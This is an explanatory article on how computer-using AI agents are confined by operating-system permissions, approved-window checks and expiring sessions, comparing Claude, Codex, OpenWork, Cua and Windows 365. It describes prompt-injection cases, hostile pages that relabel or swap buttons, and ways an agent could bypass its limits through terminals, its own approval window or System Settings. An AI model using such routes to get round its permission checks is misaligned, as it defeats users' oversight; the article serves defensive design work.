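# Scoped Permissions for Computer-Using AI Agents: Window Limits, Session Limits and Operating-System Isolation

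## What an agent receives when it is allowed to control a desktop

A computer-using agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical interface by reading the screen and sending mouse and keyboard input. The model usually runs on its maker's servers and has no direct access to the user's machine. A local program, the helper, captures the screen, sends the image to the model, and turns the model's replies into clicks and keystrokes. The helper also checks what the agent is allowed to do.

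Several companies offer computer-using agents for ordinary personal computers, where the user has already signed in to mail, cloud storage and an employer's systems. To keep an agent to its task, the makers use scoped permissions, which limit the target (an app or a window), the kind of action, and the time allowed. For example, a user might let an agent operate a spreadsheet until a report is finished. The spreadsheet is the approved window, and the session is the period in which the permission holds. How much these limits protect the user depends on what access the operating system gave the agent before the product applied them.

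### One cycle of capture and action

OpenAI documents the cycle for developers who build their own agents. The developer's program sends the user's task to the model and tells it that a computer is available. The model's first reply may be just a request for a screenshot, so the program captures the screen and sends the image back. The model then returns an ordered list of actions. OpenAI's example lists two, a left click at the point 405 across and 157 down, then typing the word "penguin". The available actions are click, double-click, drag, move, scroll, press keys, type, wait, and take a screenshot.

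The reply's "completed" status means only that the model has finished generating its request. Nothing has happened on the desktop yet. The helper still has to translate each entry into operating-system input, in order, then capture the changed screen and return it. The loop repeats until a reply contains no actions.

A coordinate-based click specifies a point on the screen, not a button. The click goes to whatever is there when the input arrives, which may be a dialog that opened after the last screenshot. OpenAI's sample code, which lets a model click one control on a mock parcel-pickup page, guards against this by comparing the coordinates with the control's current position before each click. It repeats the check at the moment of clicking because the page may have changed since the first check. These checks are part of the developer's code and are not supplied by the model or the operating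 system.

Some agents send scripts instead of single actions. OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model write a script, for instance in Python with PyAutoGUI, a library that controls the mouse and keyboard, and that the helper run it. One script can contain many clicks, along with loops and conditions, so the helper has to inspect a program rather than a short list of clicks. The environment that runs the script then has to enforce any rule about individual clicks. OpenAI leaves it to the developer to enforce permission rules there.

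### Accessibility and Screen Recording

On a Mac, an agent can't see the screen or act on it until the user turns on two permissions in the Privacy & Security settings. Accessibility lets Claude click, type and scroll, and Screen Recording lets it see what is on the screen, according to *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, Anthropic's guide to screen control in its command-line coding agent. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, needs the same two permissions, according to OpenAI's *Computer Use*.

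macOS grants screen recording and accessibility permissions to a program as a whole, and neither setting lets the user choose which windows the program may record or control. Apple's *Control access to screen and system audio recording on Mac* describes a list of apps with an on-off control beside each. The only finer choice is to allow audio recording without screen recording. Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac* describes giving an app access to the whole Mac, and warns that this includes contacts, calendar and other information. A program can check whether it has accessibility permission by calling AXIsProcessTrusted, which returns only a yes or no for the process and no information about which windows it may operate.

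macOS does have a grant with a target in it. The Automation permission covers commands that one app sends to another, and UNC Asheville's *Understanding privacy controls* gives the example of Sublime Text, a text editor, that needs to control Finder, the Mac's file manager. The user's consent there concerns a pair of apps. Simulated clicks and keystrokes do not travel by that route, so the pairing does not constrain them. For capture, too, a narrower path exists. When Apple began asking users to renew screen-recording grants every month, the prompt told them that the app wanted to "bypass the system private window picker", as MacRumors' *macOS Sequoia Will Require Users to Update Screen Recording App Permissions Monthly* (2024) reported. An app with the full Screen Recording permission goes around that picker and takes the screen directly.

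The Accessibility permission also lets an agent read what is in an app's windows, even if the user withholds Screen Recording. Every Mac app describes its windows and controls in a structure called the accessibility tree, so that screen readers can announce them to blind users, and the Accessibility permission opens this structure to other programs. Starry Hope, a small site that publishes hands-on guides, tested a free tool that lets a coding agent work through the tree. The agent read the text in a browser extension's pop-up and pressed buttons by name, and it needed Screen Recording only for screenshots.

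The same test showed that the permission belonged to the terminal app, because the tool ran inside Claude Code, which ran inside the terminal. Anthropic's troubleshooting advice is consistent with this, as it tells users to look for their terminal app in the Screen Recording list. The same permission can also cover other programs that the user starts from that terminal.

Sources differ on what macOS 27 calls the Accessibility permission. A developer in the Apple forum thread *Supported mechanism to provision Accessibility for an MDM-managed security agent* reported that a late beta renamed it "Device Control and Data Access". Starry Hope uses the new name for macOS 27, and a September reply in dmccluskey's *New popups to manage* (2026), a thread for Mac administrators, suggests that the general release kept it. Apple's own macOS 27 guide and the agent makers still use the old name. Hexnode's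 *Take Control of macOS System Events* (2026) describes a separate Post Event setting, which controls whether an app may send input events through Apple's graphics interface. OpenClaw, another agent, asks for Event Posting, Accessibility and Screen Recording, as well as a capability grant of its own. These settings limit the helper by kind of action but not by window.

Any narrower limit on an agent that uses these permissions therefore comes from the agent's maker. OpenAI says that the macOS permissions let Codex see and operate apps, while Codex's own approvals determine which apps. Anthropic's agent likewise asks the user to approve each app once per session.

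macOS does keep some decisions for a person. Starry Hope asked Claude Code to turn on Screen Recording for a newly installed screenshot app. The agent opened System Settings, found the switch and flipped it. macOS then demanded the user's password before the change took effect, and the tool could not type into that field. An agent with Accessibility can thus reach the very panel that lists permissions, and in this trial a password requirement, not the scope of the grant, was what held it back.

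### Ambient authority

A program has ambient authority when its powers come from the account it runs under and were not granted for the task. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026), a paper on efficiently copying a live desktop for agents to work in, treats this as a central security problem, since the agent often inherits the privileges of the user or machine it controls. The paper lists what a desktop commonly holds, including browser cookies, SSH keys (files that log a developer in to remote servers), API tokens (which do the same for online services), source code, personal files, and access to an organisation's internal systems.

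An agent can use a session cookie without reading it. If the user has signed in to webmail, the browser attaches the cookie to whatever the page sends, so the mail server receives a message from the user's account whether the user or the agent pressed the button. OpenAI warns Codex users about this and asks them to review the agent's actions on websites as if they were taking those actions themselves. A desktop mail program that stays signed in creates the same exposure. Keys and tokens, by contrast, are usually stored in files, which a terminal or file manager can open or copy.

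Huang and colleagues tried to measure how far this authority exceeds what a task needs. They used application tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of computer work, and recorded the files opened and the system calls made (a program's requests to the core of the operating system). The unrestricted machine exposed more than 400 system calls and over 100,000 files. Agents and people doing the same tasks used roughly a quarter of the calls and orders of magnitude fewer files than were available. This gap shows that blanket access is unnecessary for such tasks. The counts are less useful for judging harm, because a private key and a desktop wallpaper each count as one file, and sending a disastrous email uses much the same system calls as sending a harmless one.

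Since macOS 10.15, apps have needed the user's consent to read Documents, Downloads, the Desktop, iCloud Drive or network volumes, according to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*. The macOS 27 beta went further for some apps. Tsai's *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* reproduces an observation that Firefox's profile folder became inaccessible from the terminal. These rules restrict programs that open files directly, but an agent that clicks through Finder or Firefox can still reach the files, because the rules apply only to the app it is using, which already has access.

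### Where a limit sits, and what it must check

An approved-window rule is normally an application-level boundary, enforced by the agent product's own code. Under operating-system isolation, the kernel, the display system or a hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) limits a process whatever it tries to do. A sandbox uses this isolation to restrict the files, network and other processes a program can reach. Anthropic's agent has both kinds of boundary. Its shell commands can run in a sandbox, but its screen control works on the user's actual desktop, and Anthropic warns that the trust boundary there is different.

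The usual standard for judging either kind is complete mediation, a principle set out in Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It requires a system to check authority for every access to every protected object. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that the system needs a reliable way to identify the source of each request, and that it should be wary of reusing an earlier check to save time, because authority may have changed since. OpenAI's second comparison at the moment of the click follows the same reasoning, although it addresses possible changes to the page rather than to the user's permission.

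macOS checks whether the helper may send input at all, and the helper checks whether the input is meant for an approved window. The second check covers only what passes through the helper. Anthropic's agent uses screen control last, after trying a dedicated connector for the service, a shell command, and a browser extension. In Codex, file edits and shell commands follow separate sandbox and approval settings. A product can therefore check every click its model requests and still leave the document shown in the window reachable by another route, such as a shell command. Whether mediation is complete depends on whether the goal is to protect the window or the data it displays.

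### Three cases

In the simplest case, the model makes a mistake, such as misreading a label, forming a bad plan, or clicking where a button used to be. Nobody is directing these mistakes, so what they affect is more or less accidental, but the damage can be lasting. Huang and colleagues mention overwritten documents, deleted directories and changed system settings.

Prompt injection occurs when text or images in the content an agent reads act as instructions. A web page or an email might contain a line telling the agent to forward the user's files to a given address. The attack is possible because the model receives the user's request and the contents of the screen together, and has to infer which words carry the user's authority. OpenAI tells developers that text in a page, document or tool result cannot grant permission or override the user. That rule is right, but a model that mistakes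 injected text for the user's instructions will not apply it, so OpenAI also wants controls in the application and the execution environment. The helper still works correctly during such an attack, because it receives a well-formed request from the model and runs all its checks. The attacker therefore tries to find a harmful action that those checks permit.

The third case is local compromise, in which an attacker controls the helper, perhaps through a corrupted update or a software library it depends on, or controls another program on the machine. This can happen even when the model is behaving perfectly. An attacker who controls the helper has its Accessibility and Screen Recording permissions and can skip the product's checks. Any other compromised program can act without going through the helper, and its reach depends on the account it runs under and the permissions it has or can use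 through other programs.

A limit has to be judged separately against each of these, because one that works against the first may not work against the others. In OpenAI's parcel-pickup sample, for example, the code permits only a screenshot or a left click on one control. If the model misjudges the coordinates, the code rejects the click and no harm is done. The code also rejects typing or clicks elsewhere that injected text asks for, though the text could still distort the answer the model reports to the user. If an attacker has rewritten the code, the check offers no protection, and any limit on the damage has to come from outside that code.

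## Limiting the agent to an approved app or window

An approved-window rule combines two limits that a product can set separately. One sets which windows the agent can see, through the pictures and text that the helper sends to the model. The other sets which windows the agent can operate, through the clicks and keystrokes that the helper sends to them. An agent asked to comment on a contract only needs to read the window, but one asked to help with a form needs to operate the window too.

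### Limits on what the agent sees

The most direct method is to capture only the approved window. OpenWork's *Work in desktop apps* (version of 8 September 2026) describes a Mac agent that reads and captures the window the user has selected. ChatGPT's desktop app can take a single capture on request. According to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, when the user presses both Command keys, the app attaches an "Appshot" of the frontmost window to the chat. Both products also collect whatever text the captured app makes available. This text can include content that the image doesn't show, because a text field often exposes its whole contents to accessibility software, including lines that have scrolled out of view.

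Some material inside an approved window may still be too sensitive to send. OpenWork leaves standard password fields out of the text and masks them in the picture, but only if the app marks them correctly. A custom password box that the developer forgot to label is not masked, so OpenWork asks users to enter passwords themselves.

According to Anthropic, when Claude starts controlling the screen from the command line, a helper hides the other visible apps and brings them back at the end of the turn. This limits both what Claude can see and what it can operate, since a hidden window can't appear in a screenshot or receive a stray click.

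The user's terminal is an exception. It stays on the screen so that the user can follow the session, but the helper leaves it out of the screenshots because, according to Anthropic, prompts shown in the terminal could otherwise feed back into the model. If the terminal overlaps an approved app, however, the screenshot may show a button that the terminal covers on the real screen, and a click there would land on the terminal. Anthropic's rule that Claude can control only approved apps should prevent this, but its documentation does not explain how the helper handles the overlap.

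Hiding everything else also stops the user from working. Android Authority reported that Claude became able to work in the background in early September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* (version of 14 November), this is the default on macOS 15 and later. Claude works in background windows without taking over the pointer or keyboard, and it asks for permission the first time in each session that a task needs the full screen. Users can choose the older arrangement in the settings. The page still warns that Claude can see any information visible on the screen or in the apps the user has approved.

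### Choosing a window and a mode

OpenWork's September design set both limits in one step. When a task needed an app, an approval dialog named the app and the task, and the user chose a window and one of three modes. "Read a window" gave the agent text and screenshots but did not let it click or type. "Use app controls" also let it operate the buttons, fields and menus that the app exposed to accessibility software, while the user kept control of the pointer. "Use mouse and keyboard" let it send ordinary input to the approved window, but only while that window was in front.

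The approval lasted up to 15 minutes, and OpenWork had to ask again to change the app or the mode. It could not access terminals, the system's permission settings or its own app in any mode. The preview also did not support arbitrary keyboard shortcuts or background mouse and keyboard input.

This example is still useful because it describes the limits in more detail than the larger products do, but it is out of date. By 30 November, OpenWork selected the window automatically, without an approval prompt, though it still captured only that window.

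### The helper's check before each input

After the model replies and before the click happens, the helper has to decide whether the grant allows the action. The pseudocode below shows one way to do this. Lines marked "documented" match behaviour that OpenWork described in September. Lines marked "reconstruction" are steps that a helper would need to enforce the rule but that OpenWork does not describe in detail. The order of the steps is also a reconstruction.

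```
function handle(action, grant, last_view):

    if grant has expired or the user has paused it:      # documented
        refuse

    window = find the approved window
    if window is unavailable:                           # documented
        look again
    if a different app owns window:                     # reconstruction
        refuse

    if window has moved or changed since last_view:     # documented
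        look again

    if action has a position:
        point = convert position to screen coordinates  # reconstruction
        if point lies outside window:                   # reconstruction
            refuse
        if another window covers point:                 # reconstruction
            look again

    if grant.mode does not permit action:               # documented
        refuse
    if action is mouse or keyboard input
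       and window is not in front:                      # documented
        pause

    send action
```

"Look again" means the helper takes a new screenshot of the window before it sends any input. The safest version drops the pending action and returns the new screenshot to the model, because the model chose that action based on the old screenshot.

The ownership test can't rely on the window's title, since any program can give its window any title. The helper has to query the operating system for the process that owns the window, then confirm that this process is the app the user approved.

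Converting coordinates is a less obvious source of mistakes. Anthropic gives the example of a 16-inch MacBook Pro, whose screen Claude Code captures at 3456 by 2234 pixels and shrinks to roughly 1372 by 887 before sending it to the model. If the model outputs a click at (400, 300), the helper has to multiply both numbers by about 2.52 to get the screen position, (1008, 756). If the picture showed only one window, the helper must also add the window's position on the screen. An error in this arithmetic can send the click to the wrong window even when the model picked the right button, so the check that the point lies inside the window has to come after the conversion.

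A point inside the approved window's rectangle can belong to a different window, because windows overlap. The helper must therefore determine which window is on top at that point.

Keystrokes have no screen position, so they go to whichever window has the keyboard focus. This is why OpenWork's third mode worked only with the approved window in front, and why the session paused when the user switched to another app. This restriction is still slightly loose, because a dialog from the same app can have the focus while the approved window is visible behind it.

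Cua Driver is a program that developers use to give agents control of a desktop. Every request must pass a single authorization check before it touches the desktop, according to the 29 October 2026 version of Cua's *Set permissions*. The check has several layers, including an administrator's policy, a user's policy and a manifest of permitted apps and tools, and each layer can only narrow what the others allow. The agent can't change these settings through its own requests. The policies can also restrict the content of an action. In one example, the agent may type at most 500 characters at a time and scroll at most 20 units in either direction.

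Cua's manifest has one switch for both full-display capture and input by screen coordinates. The switch is separate from the list of apps, and Cua advises keeping it off unless the task needs it. Grouping the two makes sense because a request to click at a point on the display, unlike a request to click in a named app's window, doesn't identify the window to check, so the helper has to work out what is there.

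### The race between check and click

The screen can change after the helper checks it but before the click arrives, so what the helper found may no longer be true. Programmers call this kind of flaw a time-of-check to time-of-use race.

Suppose the helper captures a window showing a "Cancel" button. The model takes three seconds to process the picture and request a click on the button. The helper then runs its checks in a few thousandths of a second and passes the click to the operating system, which delivers it a moment later. The gap between the capture and the checks is therefore much longer than the gap between the checks and the delivery.

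Checking the window a second time, as OpenAI's parcel-pickup sample does, addresses the long gap while the model is working. Comparing the window with the last screenshot should reveal any dialog that opened in that time.

The short gap between the check and the click is much harder to remove, because the helper, the app and the window system are separate programs that run at the same time. A calendar reminder can appear over the approved window after the helper has finished checking, and because the click carries only a position, it goes to the reminder. This is unlikely for any one click, but an agent that sends thousands of clicks will occasionally click the wrong window, and the result depends on what was under the pointer.

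A web page can also cause a change deliberately, by detecting when the pointer arrives and swapping the button underneath it before the click. The window has not moved, no other window covers it, and the point is still inside it, so every geometric test passes. Only a comparison of the window's contents could catch the change, and if the helper makes that comparison before moving the pointer, it will miss the swap that follows.

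The helper could compare contents more strictly, but it might then stop for harmless changes. OpenWork notes that animations can make visual input pause for another observation. A progress bar changes constantly without affecting the meaning of the buttons around it, so a helper that requires identical pictures may never click in that window. Ignoring small differences avoids this problem, but the helper may then miss a change of recipient in an email, which also alters very few pixels.

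A new screenshot can show out-of-date content. Starry Hope tested hypruse, a tool that lets a coding agent operate windows on a Linux desktop, and found that windows on a hidden workspace stopped redrawing. After the agent had clicked a test window's button four times, screenshots still showed the window in its original red. The testers fixed this with a setting that keeps such windows drawing at up to 15 frames a second. Without it, a helper that compared two new screenshots would have found them identical and missed the change.

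Cua's sessions all share one screen, one keyboard and one focus, so Cua accepts native input one action at a time. This stops two agents from mixing their keystrokes, but the user and other apps can still change the screen. Cua relies partly on the agent to handle changes between a snapshot and the action that follows. The agent instructions in SkillsMP's *cua-driver* require a fresh snapshot before each action and warn that the process "silently breaks" without one. This is weaker than a check in the helper, because the model may not follow the instructions.

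### Operating controls by name or by position

The race is less severe when the agent does not depend on screen positions. With accessibility-based control, the model picks a control from the accessibility tree, and the helper sends the app a request to press it or change its value. A notification that appears on top does not intercept the request, because it goes to the control rather than to a screen position.

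Starry Hope's testers watched an agent use this method to play a memory card game that it had just written. Each card had an accessible name, such as "Card 1", and the agent pressed the cards by name from its first move. The pointer stayed where the testers had left it, and they typed notes in another window while the agent played. The agent still needed screenshots to see which cards were face up. OpenWork's app-controls mode offered roughly this arrangement, with the user keeping control of the pointer.

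Text entry can work the same way. The helper can send keystrokes, which go to whatever has the focus, or it can set a field's value directly. Cua recommends setting the value directly in most cases, because this avoids the focus problems of minimised windows and uncertainty about which event makes a field accept its new value.

Naming a control does not remove the race entirely, because an app can reuse the same button for a different purpose. In a setup assistant, for example, "Continue" can first open a licence and then start an installation. If the screen changes before the helper presses the button, the helper would still find "Continue", but pressing it would start the installation instead of opening the licence.

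The method also depends on the information an app provides about its controls. Many apps label their controls badly or not at all, and OpenWork says that these apps may need visual control or the user's help. A web page's author sets its accessible labels, so a hostile page can give a purchase button the accessible label "Close". An agent that works from screenshots would see the button's visible text, while one that works from labels would read only the false name. Comparing the label with the visible text would expose some of these tricks but add work to each action.

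Pointer-based control works with almost anything on the screen, including games, drawing programs and remote desktops that show another computer as a single image. But it needs all the geometric checks in the pseudocode, and the agent usually competes with the user for the pointer and the focus. Accessibility-based control is easier to confine to one window when an app exposes its controls properly.

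### Approval by app in Claude and Codex

Claude and Codex ask the user to approve apps rather than particular windows. Claude can request several apps at once. The first time it needs an app in a session, a prompt lists the requested apps, any additional permissions, such as clipboard access, and the number of other apps Claude will hide.

The level of control depends on the kind of app. Anthropic's *Desktop application* (version of 20 September 2026) sets out three tiers, which the user can't change. Browsers and trading platforms are view-only, so Claude can see them in screenshots but can't operate them. Terminals and programming environments are click-only, so Claude can click and scroll but can't type or use keyboard shortcuts. Claude has full control of all other apps, including typing, dragging and shortcuts.

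Anthropic says the lower tiers are partly meant to steer Claude towards the browser tools and shell commands it should try before screen control. Through those tools, Claude can still use the web when the browser is view-only and run commands when the terminal is click-only.

The click-only tier stops Claude from typing a command and pressing Return, but it leaves other risks. Programming environments usually have a button that runs the current program, so one click may execute code that the agent has just written. A terminal's Edit menu has a Paste command, which might insert text from the clipboard without a keystroke. Anthropic does not say whether the helper blocks these clicks.

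The warnings in the approval prompt fit a cautious reading of the tier. Anthropic labels terminals and programming environments "Equivalent to shell access", although Claude can only click in them. The prompt also warns that Finder can read or write any file and that System Settings can change system settings. Claude can use all of these once the user agrees. Approving Finder also covers the desktop and the Dock, the strip of icons that opens other apps.

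Users of the desktop app can also list apps that Claude may not use, and the helper refuses access to them without asking. Anthropic warns that Claude may still affect a blocked app through an allowed one, for instance by clicking a link that opens a browser.

Anthropic's tier table lists trading platforms as view-only, but the safeguards listed on its November help page include blocking investment, trading and cryptocurrency apps by default. Both could be true if a user can lift the block and then gets view-only access, but neither page includes this explanation. "Full control" is a tier for one app in the table, whereas on the November page it is the setting that lets Claude take over the screen.

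Codex has a simpler rule, with no fixed tiers. In the May 2026 version of OpenAI's documentation, Codex asks before it uses an app, and the user can choose "Always allow" to skip the question in future. Codex may still ask again before a sensitive or disruptive action. OpenAI tells users to cancel the task if Codex starts using the wrong window, which suggests that approving an app does not confine the agent to one of that app's windows.

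OpenAI prevents Codex from automating terminals or itself because doing so could bypass Codex's security policies. If Codex could open Terminal and type a command, the command would run with the user's normal permissions, outside the sandbox and approval settings that govern Codex's own shell commands. If Codex could control its own window, it could click the button that approves its next request. Codex also can't authenticate as an administrator or approve the operating system's security and privacy prompts.

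An exclusion of this kind covers only the apps on its list. Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor, contains a terminal, and Anthropic groups it with Terminal and iTerm. OpenAI's text mentions only "terminal apps", so a user who allows Codex to operate a code editor may be giving it a way around the exclusion, unless the helper also treats the editor as a terminal.

OpenAI's guide of 29 August covers the same capability in the ChatGPT desktop app. Users now choose apps in the computer-use settings, where they can also remove apps from the always-allowed list. The guide doesn't list excluded apps, so the May text is still clearer about the terminal rule. TechFinitive tested the product in July for *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* and found an option to let ChatGPT use any app, which removes the per-app limit.

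These product rules matter more on Windows, where setup has no step like the two macOS permissions. Anthropic tells Windows users that setup is finished once they switch on computer use in the app, so the helper's own approvals are the first limit on the agent.

### App, window and control as units of permission

An app is the easiest unit to check, because the operating system can report which program owns a window. But an app can cover more than the user means to approve. A mail program may hold a personal account and a work account in the same sidebar. A user who approves it so that the agent can find a flight confirmation has also approved clicks in the work account, and the helper can't distinguish between the accounts because both clicks land in an approved app. Similarly, a word processor's Open command can open any document the program has access to, including ones that were closed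 when the user gave permission.

A window grant is better at separating documents, provided each document has its own window. If a user has a budget and a payroll file open side by side, the agent can work on the budget while the helper rejects clicks on the payroll file. The separation fails when tabs, sidebars or the Open command can replace a window's contents, because the window keeps the same identity and owner. OpenWork's September rules required another look when the window changed and new approval for a different app or mode, but did not mention a different document.

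A window can also be too small a unit. Operating systems often treat menus, pop-up lists and save dialogs as separate windows, so a helper that accepted only the approved window would stop the agent from using the app's menus. Accepting every window in the app would amount to an app grant. A sensible compromise is to accept menus and dialogs opened by the approved window, though the helper then has to establish which window opened them.

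The narrowest permission covers a single control, as in OpenAI's parcel-pickup sample. This works for a task the developer knows in advance. A general agent needs hundreds of controls across apps its developers have never seen, and few users would want to approve them one by one. The name of a control also doesn't show whether using it is safe. Pressing "Send" can be harmless or disastrous depending on the recipient and the text, which are in other controls. OpenWork's modes and Claude's tiers avoid the problem by limiting the kind of input instead of individual buttons.

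Browsers are the hardest case because one app, and often one window, can give an agent access to a bank account, a mailbox and an employer's systems. It makes more sense there to grant permission by website. In the browser built into Anthropic's Claude desktop app, each site and subdomain needs its own approval. Cua also lets developers list the sites an agent may use, but it won't start if the same manifest permits general clicking and typing. Those tools act on whatever tab is open, so the agent could use them on a site that isn't on the list. Cua's guidance is to run browser and desktop work in separate processes, and to give the desktop process no access to the browser.

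A single website can contain several accounts. Separate browser profiles divide them more cleanly because each profile has its own cookies. Claude's built-in browser starts with a profile that holds none of the user's saved logins. OpenAI suggests asking Codex to use a different browser so that the user can keep working in the usual one. This also limits an app grant for the second browser to the accounts the user has signed in to there.

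Hypruse limits the agent by workspace. In background mode, the agent can act only on windows in workspaces reserved for it, and Hypruse refuses any action that would move the user's pointer or take the focus. The agent opens its own apps there, so nobody has to list the windows the user already had open to exclude them. In one Starry Hope test, where the agent had to configure a laptop on a shopping site, the testers also blocked its web-search and web-fetching tools, Python, and shell commands that download pages or start a browser. This left the browser window as the only way to reach the site.

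## Limiting access to a session that ends

An approved window limits where an agent can act, but the approval also needs to expire. Otherwise, permission that a user gave for one report would still be valid weeks later, when the user had forgotten it and the agent was working on something else. The approval lasts only for a session, which ends when its time runs out, the user stops it, or the task is over.

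### The states of a session

The table shows an OpenWork session as a series of states, with the events that move it from one state to the next. It is based on the rules OpenWork released on 9 September 2026, according to Releasebot's *OpenWork Release Notes* (2026). The names of the states are not OpenWork's.

| State | What the agent can do | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | Nothing in the app yet | The user approves or refuses |
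| Active | See the approved window, and operate it if the mode allows | User input, two idle minutes, Pause, Stop, or the time limit |
| Paused | Nothing until the user resumes | The user clicks Resume or Stop |
| Expired | Nothing | A new request and approval |
| Stopped | Nothing | A new request and approval |

Each approval covered one session of at most 15 minutes. In the mode that used the mouse and keyboard, the session in effect began paused. After approval, the user also had to bring the window to the front and click Resume in a floating panel before the work started.

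When the agent controlled the mouse and keyboard, any user input paused the session, as did switching to another app. When the agent worked through accessibility controls, only input in the target app paused the session, so the user could keep typing elsewhere. A helper that follows these rules has to distinguish the user's clicks from its own, or it would pause itself after every action.

Several events could suspend the agent's access, but only the user could restore it. This helps against prompt injection, because a model that has taken instructions from a web page can't reopen a paused session by itself. The protection depends on OpenWork's rule that the agent could not operate OpenWork, including its floating panel.

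The two-minute idle pause is for cases where the user walks away after the agent has finished or got stuck. OpenWork did not specify whether the 15 minutes kept running during a pause. It would be safer if they did, because otherwise a user could approve a session in the morning, pause it, and find the approval still valid in the afternoon.

OpenWork has since replaced most of these rules. According to its change history, from version 0.18.60 the agent kept working while the user used the Mac, and the user had to click "Take over" or "Stop" to interrupt it. By late November, a new message could start another task without a new request for access, and OpenWork's guide no longer mentioned a time limit. The newer design interrupts users less, but they have to notice when the agent should stop.

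### Claude's approvals and its lock

Claude's app approvals last for the current session, but a session in Claude is much longer than one in OpenWork's September design. In the coding tab of the desktop app, each conversation is a session, and Anthropic sets no time limit on approvals in an ordinary session. If a user approves a spreadsheet app in the morning and returns to the same conversation after lunch, Claude can use the app again without asking, even if it has already finished the first task.

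Anthropic makes an exception for tasks sent from a phone. These go through Dispatch, a continuing conversation with Claude that can start coding sessions on the user's computer, sometimes without the user asking. In those sessions, each app approval expires after 30 minutes, and Claude has to ask again. The user gets a phone notification when the session needs an approval. Anthropic doesn't explain the shorter limit, but a user away from the computer is less likely to see a mistake on its screen.

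The app approvals expire after 30 minutes. Claude then loses screen access to those apps, but the session continues, and Claude can still edit files or run commands under the session's other permissions.

A separate lock prevents two sessions from controlling the same machine at once. A session takes the lock with its first screen action and keeps it until the session exits, even if the task finished earlier. A second session that tries to use the screen gets an error naming the session that holds the lock. If a session crashes, Claude Code releases the lock once it detects that the process has ended. The lock does not protect against a single agent that misuses its access.

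The user can press Esc anywhere to interrupt Claude. The helper intercepts the key press so that it can't also close a dialog in the app underneath. According to Anthropic, pressing Esc aborts the current action, brings back the hidden apps and returns control to the user, but the session keeps the lock. Esc therefore works more like a pause than a stop, because the session and its approvals remain in place for the next message.

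Typing a correction into the conversation is slower than pressing Esc because, in the desktop app, Claude reads a new message only after the current action is complete. A user who types "don't send that" while Claude is pressing Send will be too late.

### Codex and the locked Mac

Codex's "Always allow" approval doesn't end with a session, but lasts until the user removes it in the settings. OpenAI recommends it only for apps that the user trusts Codex to use automatically. Even so, the user has to approve an app without knowing every task the agent will later use it for. Always allowing a calendar app might seem harmless while the agent is only checking appointments, but the same approval would later let it send invitations to customers.

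Codex also has one of the shortest grants in any of these products. In May 2026 OpenAI added locked use, which lets Codex operate apps on a Mac whose screen is locked, for example when the user sends a task from a phone. If the user turns the feature on, Codex installs an authorization plug-in that takes part in macOS's unlocking procedure. When a task needs an app, Codex checks that the unlock attempt belongs to an active, trusted turn, meaning the agent's current work on a user's request. The Mac then unlocks briefly, while Codex covers every display and blocks people nearby from using the machine.

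If someone touches the keyboard or pointer, Codex locks the Mac again and stops unlocking it automatically until the user unlocks it by hand. A picture in MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026) shows the cover with the message "Codex is Using Your Mac" and a prompt to press any key or click to unlock.

OpenAI describes the unlock window as short-lived but doesn't say how many minutes it lasts. The short window is mainly meant to stop a passer-by, or another program on the Mac, from using the unlocked desktop. It does much less to limit the agent, which can use every allowed app while the window is open. With "Always allow" and locked use both on, Codex could work in a mail program at night with no app prompt and nobody at the screen. OpenAI advises users to stay present for sensitive tasks, and a user who follows that advice would rarely combine the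 two settings.

### A remote desktop with no maximum duration

Windows 365 for Agents gives an agent a separate computer for each session. The computer is a Cloud PC, a Windows virtual machine in Microsoft's data centres, and the agent's program borrows it from a pool. Microsoft sets no maximum duration, and a session can run for days. The session ends when the agent reports that its work is complete, when an administrator's policy ends it, or after 30 minutes without activity.

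Activity here means any request through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to call tools. Microsoft recommends that an agent waiting for outside work keep its session alive by requesting the screen size every half hour. The idle limit therefore ends a session when its program has crashed or somebody forgot to close it. It doesn't end a session when an agent is following injected instructions, because that agent keeps sending requests, or when a task has finished but its program still requests the screen size on a timer. Microsoft presents the limit as a way to avoid wasting capacity, and it suits that purpose better than it suits security.

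The session ends more completely than it would on a personal desktop. Microsoft closes the connections, resets the machine and returns it to the pool, so the next session starts from a clean installation. Unsaved work is lost, and Microsoft tells developers to save progress elsewhere at regular intervals.

Developers who rent remote desktops from other companies have to make sure the sessions end. OpenAI tells them to set a timeout, release the session even if the agent's run fails, and check the provider's dashboard if the clean-up fails. Without those steps, a crashed program could leave a desktop running and signed in to the user's accounts.

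### Ending access with the task

A time limit isn't tied to the task, so access can end too late or too soon. If a user approves 15 minutes for a form that takes four, the agent has 11 minutes of access that the user didn't mean to give. If the task takes 40 minutes, the approval expires twice before the agent finishes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "authorization decay" for authority that was valid at one point and later becomes stale or excessive. Asking for approval more often reduces the excess access, but it also wears users down until they choose a broad option such as "remember my approval".

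One alternative is to end each grant when the piece of work that justified it ends. *Lingering Authority* (2026) demonstrates this with a coding agent that must carry a timeout setting from one source file into another. At the start, a monitor gives the agent access to only the first file, its test and the program that runs the test. The agent asks to read some packaging notes, and the monitor refuses because the task doesn't need them. When the agent reaches the boundary between the two files, the monitor grants access to the second, then withdraws it as soon as the change there is complete, even though the overall task continues.

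This is harder for an agent that works through the screen. Source files have names that a monitor can match to steps in a task, but clicks in a mail program look much the same before and after the agent has found the right message. The helper could ask the model whether a step is complete, but a model influenced by injected text might answer no even when the step is complete. A time limit is cruder, but the helper can enforce it without trusting the model.

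### How much a shorter session reduces the risk

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent takes one action every 3 seconds and that each action independently has a 0.1% chance of causing harm. A session limited to 15 minutes then allows 300 actions, and the chance that at least one of them causes harm is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%.

| Session length | Actions | Chance of at least one harm |
|---|---|---|
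| 5 minutes | 100 | 10% |
| 15 minutes | 300 | 26% |
| 30 minutes | 600 | 45% |
| 2 hours | 2,400 | 91% |

If a task needs 300 actions, cutting the session from 15 minutes to 5 doesn't reduce the total risk unless the user catches something at a renewal. Each session carries less than half the original risk, but the user will approve three of them. The chance that all three pass without harm is still 0.999³⁰⁰, which leaves a total risk of 26%. The shorter limit does remove the risk from actions the task never needed, such as those an agent takes after it has finished but still has access.

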